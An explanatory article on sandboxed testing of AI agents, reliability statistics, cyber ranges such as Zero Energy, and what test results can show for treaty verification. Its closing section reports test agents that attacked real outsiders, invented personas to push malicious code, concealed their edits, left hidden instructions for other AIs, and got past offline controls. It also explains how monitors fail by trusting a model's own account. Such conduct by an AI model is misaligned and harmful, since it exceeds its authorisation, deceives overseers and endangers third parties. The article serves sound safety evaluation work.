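# Sandboxed testing of AI systems and its use in verifying international agreements

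## What a sandboxed test is, and two meanings of verification

A sandboxed test runs an AI system inside a bounded, monitored environment, so that observers can see what the system does and limit what it affects. The word "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means a set of restrictions on what an untrusted program may touch. AI researchers also use it for much larger constructions, including imitation offices, company networks and factories. They need these because many AI models now work as agents, which answer questions but also use software tools to take a series of actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or running a program. Questions and answers alone give a poor idea of what an agent will do with a mailbox, so testers have to give it one and observe what it does.

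AI companies test their own models in this way, and so do governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Both institutes run joint tests and share methods with similar bodies in other countries through a network launched in November 2024, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If states agree to limit what AI systems may do, each will want evidence that the others are complying, and test results might also provide some of that evidence.

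### The parts of a sandbox

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company built at Microsoft to test whether an agent could work out, without being told, what an office worker needed to do that day, and then do it. The software generates employees, projects and six months of events, and turns these into the mail, chat, calendar, files and business records that one employee would see on one date. In one example, three versions of a machine-learning model finish training. The version with the best score is the wrong choice because it learned from more data than the others, and a lab rule forbids comparing versions that learned from different data. The agent has to find the request among the other messages, check which data each version used, and email the right recommendation to the right person. Across 120 tasks, 17 models averaged between 0.23 and 0.70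 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

In *AI Sandboxes*, Fujitsu researchers Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose describing any sandbox by eight parts: the system under test, the environment, the boundary, the controllable inputs, the monitors, the interventions, the preserved evidence and the residual risk.

The system under test is the exact combination of model, settings, tools and safeguards that a test examines. Chen and colleagues ran all 17 models inside the same agent software with the same tools, so only the model varied. Any of those models inside different agent software would be a different system under test, and its score could well differ.

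The environment here is the simulated company. An environment can include more than files. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), for example, had earlier simulated a software start-up with colleagues played by language models, whom the agent could message, and websites that testers could reset to the same starting state. The boundary separates the environment from everything else. Chen and colleagues' agent can read and change its workspace only through the tools they supply, and its emails go to simulated mailboxes. Containment means the measures that keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside the boundary.

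Controllable inputs are the things experimenters can vary, here the employee, the date, and the visible messages and records. Monitors record what happens. In the simulated office, they compare the workspace before and after each session, and an email counts only if it reached its recipients. The agent also reports how each task went, but its report has almost no effect on the grade. This is sensible because an agent may report work as done when it is not.

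Interventions stop or restrain a system during a run. A bad email in the office harms nobody, so the office has little need of interventions, and its designers authorised every change in advance. Physical equipment needs more care. The American contractor Booz Allen wired hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers and a robotic arm, into a mock manufacturing plant and set AI models to attack it. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened. Singh and colleagues describe a warehouse robot on a test stand with a safety relay that works independently of the robot's software and trips as soon as the gripper's contact with its load exceeds a set limit.

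Preserved evidence is the record that lets somebody else check the result later: versions, configurations, logs, and notes of any intervention. If the gripper's calibration file goes missing, even a complete record of its measured forces may not be enough to support a claim about safe contact. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls, including risk from conditions that were never tested. Singh and colleagues count the warehouse robot's contact with people as a residual risk, because the test stand has no people in it. For the simulated office, residual risk would include risk from anything in real mailboxes that is missing from the generated ones.

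### Neighbouring kinds of test environment

Several other constructions share some of these parts, and people often use their names interchangeably. The table follows Singh and colleagues, who distinguish the constructions by what each one limits and what evidence it produces.

| Kind of environment | What it bounds | Evidence it yields | What that evidence cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks with a scoring rule | The tasks and data | Scores and error analyses | Behaviour outside the fixed tasks |
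| Simulator: a software model of some part of the world | The modelled world | Traces of what happened in each scenario | That the real world would respond in the same way |
| Testbed: standing infrastructure for repeatable tests of a class of systems | The equipment and its configuration | Logs and measurements | Results on other equipment or workloads |
| Cyber range: a simulated network for testing attack and defence | The network and its security perimeter | Attack traces and records of the defence | Physical consequences |
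| Digital twin: a virtual copy tied by data to a particular physical asset | The copy and its data link to the asset | Sensor data, replays and what-if analyses | That the asset is safe to deploy |
| Regulatory sandbox: a legal arrangement for trying a product under a regulator's supervision | Permissions, process and duration | Approvals, plans and reports | That the product works as intended |
| AI sandbox: a bounded environment with monitors, interventions and preserved evidence | All of the above, as far as the test requires | Traces tied to versions, settings and interventions | Anything outside the conditions that the test modelled, measured and contained |

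The categories overlap. Chen and colleagues' office can serve as a benchmark for ranking 17 models and also as a sandbox for examining what the agent could access and what the logs recorded. The regulatory sandbox differs from the others because it may involve no technical environment. OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes its usual form as temporary flexibility or waivers under a regulator's oversight.

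A recent cyber range shows how much a test depends on setting its boundaries correctly. AISI used to test hacking ability mainly with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building whole networks because such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and rarely represent defenders watching the network. The hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agent starts on one machine with no login credentials and must recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network, although the designers did not deliberately include a route to it.

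Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, with the internet switched off throughout. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. But a misconfigured router had let the models pose as machines already inside the network and reach protected services directly. The test therefore measured what an intruder could do from inside the network, which is easier than breaking in from outside, and the scores alone do not show which of the two was tested.

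A trial is harder to classify as sandboxed or not when nobody builds an environment for it. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, describes a month in which teams used frontier AI (the most capable models available) to scan the real code repositories of nine government organisations for vulnerabilities, with no simulated attacks on networks. Singh and colleagues allow for environments that are "supervised in the real world", but they also list isolation among the mechanisms a sandbox must have. These two positions are consistent only if restricted authority counts as a kind of isolation.

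Whether the trial counts as sandboxed depends on what access the AI had. If its accounts could read the code and do nothing else, the trial had a technical boundary, though a weak one. If the AI could have changed the code and the team merely told it not to, the only safeguards were that instruction and the people watching. Either version would show how the AI performs on real code, which no simulation can fully do, but only read-only access would have protected the code from a mistake that the watchers missed. It seems best to use "sandbox" only when something besides the system's obedience and a supervisor's attention limits the system's effects, and to call the other trials supervised field trials.

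### Reliability, capability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Reliability is the probability that it does what is required, over stated conditions and a stated number of uses. The number of uses makes a large difference. If a system succeeds 97% of the time and its failures are independent, the probability that it succeeds ten times in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. For a hundred uses, the probability is about 5%.

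A model's score on a single try can considerably overstate its reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so these numbers don't measure the failure rate in everyday use.

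A success rate alone also doesn't show how failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to examine four properties: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and a limit on how bad a failure can be. Its measure of consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a success rate of 50%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. Only the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, because the measure doesn't measure competence, so consistency is only one part of reliability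 as defined above. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Safety is different from reliability, because a system can be reliable at something harmful. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra was a very reliable attacker. Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks its constraints and how severe the consequences are. To score it, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a grave one as 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent therefore scores 0.99 whether it makes minor slips in 4% of tasks or deletes a production database in 1%. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because they worry that averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and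 has the same weakness. Safety in the wider sense also depends on who uses a system, for what, and with which safeguards. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science of evaluation is too young for independent tests to certify that any system is safe.

The purpose of a test affects how testers should run it. To measure capability, they use elicitation, which means getting the system to show the most it can do through better prompts, extra training, additional tools or the removal of safeguards. For example, AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. To measure how reliable a system will be in use, testers should leave the safeguards as users will find them. Test recognition, which is a system's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested, can spoil either measurement if the system then behaves differently.

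### Verification of a system and verification of a treaty

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that a model represents the real thing well enough for its intended use. Zero Energy illustrates both. Its designers did not intend the agent to reach protected services from its first machine, but the router allowed it, so the range failed to meet its own specification. A verification check could have caught that. The network also had no cloud services, real users or security team to respond to an attack. It was planned that way, so comparing it with the plan would not have flagged these omissions. Whether such a network is enough like a real company's is a question of validation. Specialists don't always follow this distinction. Chen and colleagues use "world validation" for an automatic check that every task in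 their simulated company has a required output, which engineers would call verification.

In diplomacy, verification means establishing whether a state is complying with an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by measuring the nuclear material a state has declared and looking for signs of material it has not declared. Measuring declared material resembles verification in engineering, but looking for undeclared material has no counterpart there, because engineers normally know which system they are testing.

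Suppose two states agree that neither will deploy a model able to take over a hardened network unaided, and one reports that its newest model failed to do so in all twelve test runs. An engineer could learn something about that model from the result, but the other state would also want to know whether the tested model was the one in service, whether the testers had tried hard to make it succeed, whether the runs took place as reported, and whether a stronger model was running elsewhere. The two kinds of verification can also differ when the model succeeds. If the agreement only requires each state to run the test and share the result, a state whose model takes over the network every time still complies, provided it reports this.

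The prover is the party that must show something about its AI systems, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing. Inside one company, the two are usually colleagues who both want to find faults. Between states, the prover may gain by hiding faults, and even an honest prover has secrets to protect, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Independent testing of companies falls between these situations. AISI describes part of its role as verifying what developers say about their models. Like a treaty inspector, it has reason to doubt those claims, but it examines a system rather than the conduct of a state.

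Some technical tools aim to let a prover convince a verifier without revealing the prover's secrets. An attestation is a signed statement, produced by hardware, that identifies the program a machine ran and the data it used. It often relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. These tools can help a verifier check whether a reported test took place as described, but they cannot reveal a computer that the prover never mentioned.

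## What a test result can support

A test result shows only what a system did inside the sandbox, even if the verifier has no doubt that the right model ran, the testers tried hard, and nobody altered the logs. A company deciding on a release, or a state judging a rival's compliance, wants to know what the system will do elsewhere, and a score alone is not enough to establish that.

### From the sandbox to the outside world

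Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for stating a result. Testers list the sandbox, assumptions, interventions and methods of measurement, then state what property the system has over the scenarios they ran, and with what uncertainty. Any conclusion about deployment is a separate claim, which the result supports only as far as the listed assumptions justify.

The words "actually ran" limit the claim to conditions that were tested. A driving simulator may have a rain setting, but the setting provides no evidence about driving in rain until someone runs the car through it and measures how the sensors and controls respond. The form also separates the measured property from the conclusion people want to draw. For example, the measured property may be an agent's score in Microsoft's simulated office, while a buyer wants to know whether the agent can handle a real employee's mail.

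Drawing the buyer's conclusion from that score requires six kinds of assumption. Fidelity assumptions concern how well the environment represents whatever affects the result. For the office, this means the generated messages and records. For a robot, it includes the force of contact and the delay before a command takes effect. Coverage assumptions concern which events the runs included and where an attacker could start from. If no message in a test tries to trick the agent, the score provides no evidence about fraud. Observability assumptions concern what the monitors can miss. If an agent altered a record in the office and then restored it, comparing the records before and after the run would not reveal the change. Containment assumptions concern the most harm that can occur during the run.

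Transfer assumptions justify applying a test result to the setting where the system will be used. Roboticists can sometimes check these assumptions directly. In SIMPLER, a method for evaluating robots that handle objects, researchers run the same control programs on matching tasks in simulation and in reality, then compare how the programs rank in each. If the rankings agree, that supports using the simulator to pick the better program for those tasks, but safety around people needs separate evidence. With language models, the transfer assumption can also fail because a model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Governance assumptions concern who may review the records and how the result is used in a decision.

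A false assumption can undermine a conclusion whether or not it is stated, but writing it down makes it easier to identify which assumption a counterexample disproves. If a robot's gripper briefly pressed too hard and the monitors missed it, the observability assumption was wrong, and readers can see which conclusions depended on it.

The scoring needs the same scrutiny, because an estimate of reliability depends on how accurately the results are judged. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recounts a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 55 of which were valid. GPT-4 rejected only one valid plan, but it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A tester who relied on GPT-4 alone would have reported a success rate of 92% instead of 55%, and running more problems would not have corrected the error.

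### Fifteen dimensions and the weakest-link rule

To judge how well a test supports a claim, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions. These fall roughly into three groups.

| What the dimensions concern | Dimensions | An example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control and records of the experiment | Controllability; observability; containment; reproducibility; portability of scenarios to other tools | The logs leave out the variable that would explain a failure |
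| Resemblance to real conditions | Fidelity of sensors and surroundings; timing; network realism; realism of machinery and its responses; use of production software and hardware; evidence of transfer to reality; realistic attacks and faults | An idealised motor hides the effect of an unsafe command |
| Scale and accountability | Scalability; openness to audit; governance records | Paperwork takes the place of technical validation |

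Each dimension is graded strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear, and "unclear" counts as absent when somebody wants to rely on the claim. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because they would imply more precision than the evidence usually has. The grades depend on the claim, so the same network logs may be strong evidence that an attack occurred and weak evidence that a factory would survive it. Reproducibility needs particular care because a laboratory can repeat its own result perfectly in an unrealistic environment. Rerunning a test in another country raises further difficulties.

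Singh and colleagues graded whole families of sandboxes for physical and industrial systems against the deployment claims typical of each field. No family received a strong grade for sensors and surroundings, for machinery, or for transfer to reality. The grades are the researchers' own judgments from published work, but they suggest that evidence is most lacking in the areas that matter most for applying sandbox results to the outside world.

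A deployment claim, under their weakest-link rule, can be no stronger than the lowest grade among its necessary dimensions. A dimension is necessary if its failure alone would defeat the argument. In symbols, if Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions for claim D, and e(d) is the grade of dimension d, the limit on the claim is

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

One of the four worked cases concerns an agent that uses software tools. WebArena provides copies of web applications on the testers' own servers, and ToolSandbox provides tools whose state carries over from one action to the next. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks in these environments, and someone concludes from this that it can safely operate real accounts.

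The tests can provide strong observability and reproducibility if the testers fix the version of every task and keep complete records of what the agent did. Safe use of real accounts also depends on containment, meaning permission controls that stop the agent from exceeding its authority, but the tests provide no evidence about those controls. If the testers left out indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the evidence on attacks is weak. The evidence that consequences in the test would match those in real use is also weak if the test included no irreversible actions, such as some payments or deletions. Whether the agent could cause physical damage doesn't matter because the claim is only about software.

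The lowest grade is "absent", so the tests do not support the claim at all. If the testers built permission controls, attacked them thoroughly and raised containment to strong, support for the claim would rise only to weak, because attacks and consequences would still be weak. Both would have to improve before it could rise again. Running ten thousand more ordinary tasks would not change the grade. The original tests do support a narrower claim, that the agent completed the recorded tasks with the authority it had in the sandbox.

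Averaging the grades would give a worse answer. If absent counts as 0, weak as 1, moderate as 2 and strong as 3, the original five grades average 1.6, which is between weak and moderate, even though nobody has checked whether the agent can exceed its permissions. Collecting more of the evidence that is easy to get would raise the average further.

A claim can be much less certain than the least certain assumption behind it. If it needs five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. Singh and colleagues allow for this by treating the lowest grade as an upper limit on what a reader may conclude, and they say that it does not measure the probability of safety.

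The rule can also be too strict, because one safeguard sometimes catches what another misses. If a permission control misses 10% of harmful actions and a human reviewer independently misses 10% of those that reach them, only 1% get through. Taking the weaker safeguard as the limit would miss this benefit. Singh and colleagues therefore restate the claim so that it covers the agent together with its safeguards and has its own list of necessary dimensions. This works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the permission control and the reviewer both rely on the agent's summary of its planned action, one misleading summary defeats both.

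The rule seems right as a veto when several conditions must all hold, but it should not replace a model of how safeguards combine. It also leaves much to the judgment of whoever lists the necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues derive the list from the possible hazards and any applicable standards, and they forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. Where no standard determines the list, two states could agree on every grade and still reach opposite verdicts because they used different lists, so they should agree on the list before the test.

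### How much a clean record proves

Even if a sandbox matched the world perfectly, a limited number of runs would leave some uncertainty. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

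(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is just under 1%. Showing a failure rate under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

Under these bounds, a system that passed 300 runs without a failure could still fail almost ten times a day if people used it a thousand times a day. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and testers would then need a total of 473 runs, with no second failure, to get it back under 1%.

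The calculation also fails if a prover can choose which test to report. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the prover repeats the 300-run test ten times, the chance that at least one test shows no failures is about 40%. A verifier therefore needs to know how many tests the prover ran, not just the result of the one reported.

Independence is often a bad assumption for AI systems. Testers commonly run the same scenario several times, and a scenario that causes one failure is likely to cause others. If m runs of each scenario have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs. Dividing the number of runs by that factor gives the number of independent runs that would be about as informative. For 30 scenarios repeated 10 times each, with a correlation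 of 0.5, this is

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 300 / 5.5, or about 55.

The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

Suppose some scenarios never cause a failure and the others do so in half of their runs, which gives a correlation close to 0.5. A bad scenario has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten runs, so if no run fails, all 30 scenarios are almost certainly harmless. But 30 harmless scenarios can only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 9.5% of all such scenarios are bad. Since bad scenarios cause a failure half the time, the bound on the overall failure rate is half of 9.5%, or a little under 5%. The exact bound depends on how failures cluster, and if failure rates vary more smoothly between scenarios, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a bound of about 3.4%.

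More repeats would hardly help, because with 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of runs can never exceed 60. Three hundred independently chosen scenarios, run once each, would count as 300 runs. If no run fails, testers also can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every outcome is the same. They have to estimate it from earlier versions or similar systems that did fail. AISI has published a statistical framework called HiBayES for evaluations whose results fall into groups like these.

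### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions, has 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote the first question in each family to test a single skill, and kept it only if it was easy to explain, it needed no expertise, and a model's failure on it would look absurd.

The lenient score counts a family as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of four tries, and the strict score requires success in all four. The five best models all reached 100% on the lenient score, so they had the ability each family called for. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

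Some of this gap comes from repeating the test, since a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries gives about an 89% chance of succeeding on all four. The leading models' average of 85.8% therefore doesn't imply a hidden weakness beyond the errors already reflected in their single-try scores.

The errors were also unevenly distributed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text and symbols. Someone who never gives a model pictures would see fewer errors than the overall score suggests. Software engineers call the mix of demands that a system meets in use its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes this idea as a link between testing and actual use. A reliability figure is incomplete without such a profile, because the failure rate depends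 on what the user asks. If a system fails on 0.1% of text questions and 5% of picture questions, it will fail about 0.6% of the time for a user who asks 10% picture questions and about 2.6% of the time for one who asks 50%.

Which score matters more depends on the purpose of the test. The strict score matters more for a system that runs payroll, but the lenient score is the better guide to a dangerous capability, because an attacker may need to succeed only once and can often try again.

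### Zero Energy as a hard case

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, tested a dangerous capability. Even one success would have been informative, and the two newest OpenAI models succeeded 23 times between them. The network was a serious obstacle, with three separately administered sections, protected internal traffic and automatic defences on its machines. Help Net Security reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

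The models received only the goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier, easier AISI range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate, by the same calculation as for a clean record. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 out of 11, the bound is 76%. AISI reasonably excluded another GPT-6 Astra run that was cut short by an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%. More runs would tighten these bounds, but at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

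These bounds apply to one network and one starting position. All 12 runs repeat that scenario, and with a correlation of 0.5 between them, they count as fewer than two independent runs when used to support a claim about company networks in general. Any wider conclusion depends on how closely Zero Energy resembles other networks.

Some differences between the test network and real company networks made the attack easier, and others made it harder. It was easier because there were no security staff, the router was faulty, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked poorly on the simulated machines. The attack was harder because the network was small, with no users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that intruders often exploit. In Infosecurity Magazine's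 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, notes that the test network may be more secure than many real company networks. Nobody can simply add up these differences to find out whether attacking a real network is easier or harder.

The weakest-link rule is more useful here, because each difference matters to some claims and not to others.

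| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Necessary evidence with the lowest grade | Support from Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over this network from an inside position, with its safeguards off | Records of the runs | Strong |
| It can break into this network from outside | Runs that had to get past the outer machines | Absent |
| It can take over other hardened company networks from inside | Resemblance between this network and others | Weak |
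| It can do so while a capable security team is watching | Runs against active defenders | Absent |
| The public version, with safeguards on, would do so | Runs with the safeguards on | Absent |

"Absent" here means the test provides no evidence either way. Haigh warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks unaided. These positions are compatible because his estimate combines the test with the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many companies protect themselves, which the test did not measure.

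A model meets OpenAI's threshold for a "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, published by cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI considers the models' behaviour to support OpenAI's judgment that both have reached the threshold. Zero Energy fits the second criterion fairly well, since the models had only a goal and worked out their own approach. It fits the words "from start to finish" less well, because the router let the models skip the first stage.

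A different test supplies some of the missing evidence on real systems. The security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the most difficult. Together, the two tests are evidence that GPT-6 Astra can find new flaws in some real products and can move through a hardened network. They don't show that it can do both in a single attack on a defended company, because neither test included that combination.

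The older GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than GPT-6.2 Astra's successes. If a model fails 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, which would give an attacker a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A failure may also reflect the time or money that the testers allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so with a five-hour limit it would have failed all 12 attempts instead of succeeding in all 12. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a treaty that relied on states to show that their models *cannot* do it would need much more evidence, from tests with an agreed budget for each attempt.

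Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start models both inside and outside the network. This would provide evidence about whether models can break in from outside. Evidence about active defenders would also require adding people or software to the range that respond during an attack.

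## Containment, and the price it exacts in realism

In 2026, AI agents that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing attacked people and organisations that had no part in the tests. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic wrongly believed that its agents had none, and OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline. Testers can prevent all of this, but most of the precautions also make a test less realistic.

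### The layers that contain a test

Testers normally use several layers of containment, because any one of them can fail.

| Layer | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine: the agent's commands run on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer | The real computer underneath, and the tester's other systems | A flaw in the software that separates the two |
| Network limits | Everybody else's systems | A wrong setting, or a permitted service that can itself reach the internet |
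| Restricted credentials | Whatever the agent manages to reach, since it can do only what its passwords and keys allow | The agent finds other credentials |
| Live monitoring | Anyone the agent might harm if a run continued | The monitor doesn't know what the task allows, or believes a false explanation |
| A means of stopping the run | The same people, once somebody has noticed a problem | Nobody has rehearsed it, or the alarm comes too late |

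OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested boundaries. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the sandbox from the computer, and a network perimeter cuts the group of computers off from the internet. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine must still get through the perimeter to reach the public.

Credentials matter most after a boundary has failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the environment, where the agent can't take them. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly and rehearsing the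 emergency shutdown.

A monitor prevents harm only if it acts before the agent's action takes effect. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors that read the records afterwards can find past incidents, but they can also miss them. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents and found that one examining the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the targets were simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account is likely to fail when the agent has convinced itself of something false.

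Anthropic also requires every prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase this as instructions rather than descriptions. If somebody has left the connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. Clear instructions make an agent less likely to try something harmful, but they can't replace the layers in the table.

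### Why realistic tests are harder to contain

A person attacking a company would look things up, download tools and perhaps write to employees. A test that prevents all of this may understate how much a model could help an attacker. AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests for this reason. It also switches off the developers' filters against dangerous requests, as it did for Zero Energy. The tested model therefore has fewer safeguards than the public version and more access than most users would give it, so the test environment has to provide the protection that the filters normally provide.

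Smaller permissions also force testers to trade realism for containment. An agent that writes software needs access to standard code packages. The tester can connect it to the public package library, filter that connection, or supply a copy of the library. The public library is the most realistic option, but an agent that can reach it may also be able to publish something there. A filtered connection is only as safe as the filter. An agent restricted to a copy can't use it to harm anyone outside, but the copy contains only the packages its builders thought to include.

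### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models were tested over 122 runs, and in each run the agent had to solve a security challenge. In 10 runs, the agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

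In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases it credits this to human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

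The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network and ended all the runs within an hour. The alarm came from general security monitoring, as AISI had no monitor that followed the agents as they worked.

AISI gives four explanations. The agent kept looking for other routes when the intended one proved hard. The tasks were difficult, and in some runs an incorrectly written prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The agent had open internet access, with no monitoring designed for the test. Finally, nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

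The faulty prompts can't be the whole cause, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. An explicit prohibition would have been easy to add and might have worked, but nobody knows how reliably Mythos 5 would have obeyed it. Removing open internet access is the only change that would have made the actions impossible, unless the agent escaped the sandbox.

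AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended. But AISI had deliberately left the agents a way to reach the public, so for outsiders the test resembled an unsupervised field trial.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The open connection also made these figures undependable as failure rates, because it allowed one run to affect another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

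AISI later investigated, in part, whether the model thought its targets were simulated people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repetitions of the test, the model often reached this conclusion on invalid grounds. The answer makes little difference to sandbox design. AISI (2026) said when it published the investigation that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

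### Environments that were meant to be sealed

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. Each time, the prompt had stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment, had left the connection open.

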